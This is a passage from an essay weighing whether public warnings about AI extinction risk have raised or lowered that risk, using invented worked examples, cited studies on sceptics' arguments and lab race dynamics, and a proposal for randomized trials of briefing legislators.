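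Rewarding experts for accuracy doesn't solve this problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies experts whose forecasts influence the result. It shows that for yes-or-no questions, if the expert's influence is limited, a reward scheme can make the expert's most rewarding answer arbitrarily close to a forecast that remains accurate after it influences the result. No such scheme works for more than two outcomes. Also, an expert who correctly predicted human extinction would not be alive to collect the reward.

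Bounding the net effect requires the fewest assumptions. Suppose everyone agrees that the starting risk is 10%, that warnings bring AGI one to five years closer, that each of those years adds up to one percentage point of risk, and that mitigation removes up to 30% of the total. The risk with warnings is then between 7% and 15%, a net effect of −3 to +5 points, which is too wide a range to show whether the warnings helped. If AGI came five years sooner and each year added one point, the warnings helped only if mitigation removed more than a third of the risk, and nobody has evidence of an effect near that size.

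### How the answer depends on the danger

If AI can't cause a catastrophe, warnings can't change the chance of one, so their net effect as defined here is zero. Sceptics therefore consider other effects of warnings, mainly on attention and money. The editors of Nature wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and wanted discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this view. On the sceptics' premises, a minister who works on superintelligence loses time that could have been spent tackling discrimination or fraud.

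*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this complaint into testable claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation, and turns public discussion towards the future. For each claim, the paper examines whether the effect occurs and whether the talk causes it. Companies in other industries also lobby to regulate themselves, for instance, even though they don't mention extinction. This standard is fair, but it should also apply to claims that the warnings make the world safer.

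In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that attention to one risk need not come at the expense of another, and that work on safe AI can also help with today's problems. They sort the sceptics' arguments by the kind of mistake they believe each one contains, so their survey is a better guide to replies to sceptics than to the strongest case for scepticism.

Sceptics of AI catastrophe should still count some benefits from the warnings. If AI is harmless and very useful, and warnings such as Yudkowsky's brought it forward by two years, patients get better medicines two years sooner, which a sceptic who likes AI should welcome. The warnings were purely harmful only if they had no useful effect on AI's development, or if AI does more harm than good in ordinary ways, as some critics of the industry believe.

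If the danger is real, its size can determine whether the warnings raise or lower the risk. In the first version of the worked example, two lost years add one percentage point of risk each, and the warnings then cut the total by 15%. The warnings lower the risk overall only if it starts above about 11.3%, because a percentage cut removes more when the risk is larger. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% includes risks on both sides of that threshold, since a risk of 10% rises to 10.2% but one of 20% falls to 18.7%. So people who agree about everything else can disagree about whether the warnings helped if their estimates of the starting risk differ.

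This result assumes that a lost year adds the same amount of risk whatever the starting risk. If each lost year adds a tenth of the starting risk, losing two years and cutting the resulting risk by 15% multiplies any starting risk by 1.02, so the warnings do slight harm. A lost year may well add more risk if AI is more dangerous, since safety researchers have more to prevent, but nobody knows how much more.

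### One more warning today

Someone deciding whether to publish a warning now needs to know only what difference one more would make. The earlier warnings have already done their good or harm, and their combined effect could easily have the opposite sign.

Suppose that past warnings raised the risk from 10% to 10.2%, as in the first example, and that a new warning brings AGI forward by a week. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, that week adds about 0.02 points. The new warning needs to remove only 0.2% of the existing risk to offset this. If it removes 0.5%, it lowers the risk by about 0.03 points overall, even though warnings as a whole have done harm. The one-week figure is invented too, but new warnings probably speed up AI much less than the old ones did.

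The benefits of warnings may have shrunk as well. Politicians have read the 2023 statement and would learn little from another like it. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that messages about extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation, though that was before Coxon's post. Campaigners are also trying to reach new audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that an episode of the YouTube series SciShow sponsored by the campaign group ControlAI drew 1.8 million views. That audience includes many voters and probably few future founders of AI labs.

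Warnings aimed at the labs are riskier. In Tan's model, the saviour premium causes even a real but limited disaster to speed up the race. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who found that recognising a greater threat to humanity can make people more impatient, which reduces their incentive to prevent it.

Researchers can test new warnings with randomized experiments, which they can't do for past ones. A campaign with money to brief 50 legislators could choose them at random from a list of 100, then compare how the briefed and unbriefed groups voted over the next year. This would measure votes, not the chance of catastrophe, so someone would still have to judge how much the votes affected that chance. But it would replace one of the guesses in the worked example with a measurement, and it would cost very little compared with what donors already spend on warnings.
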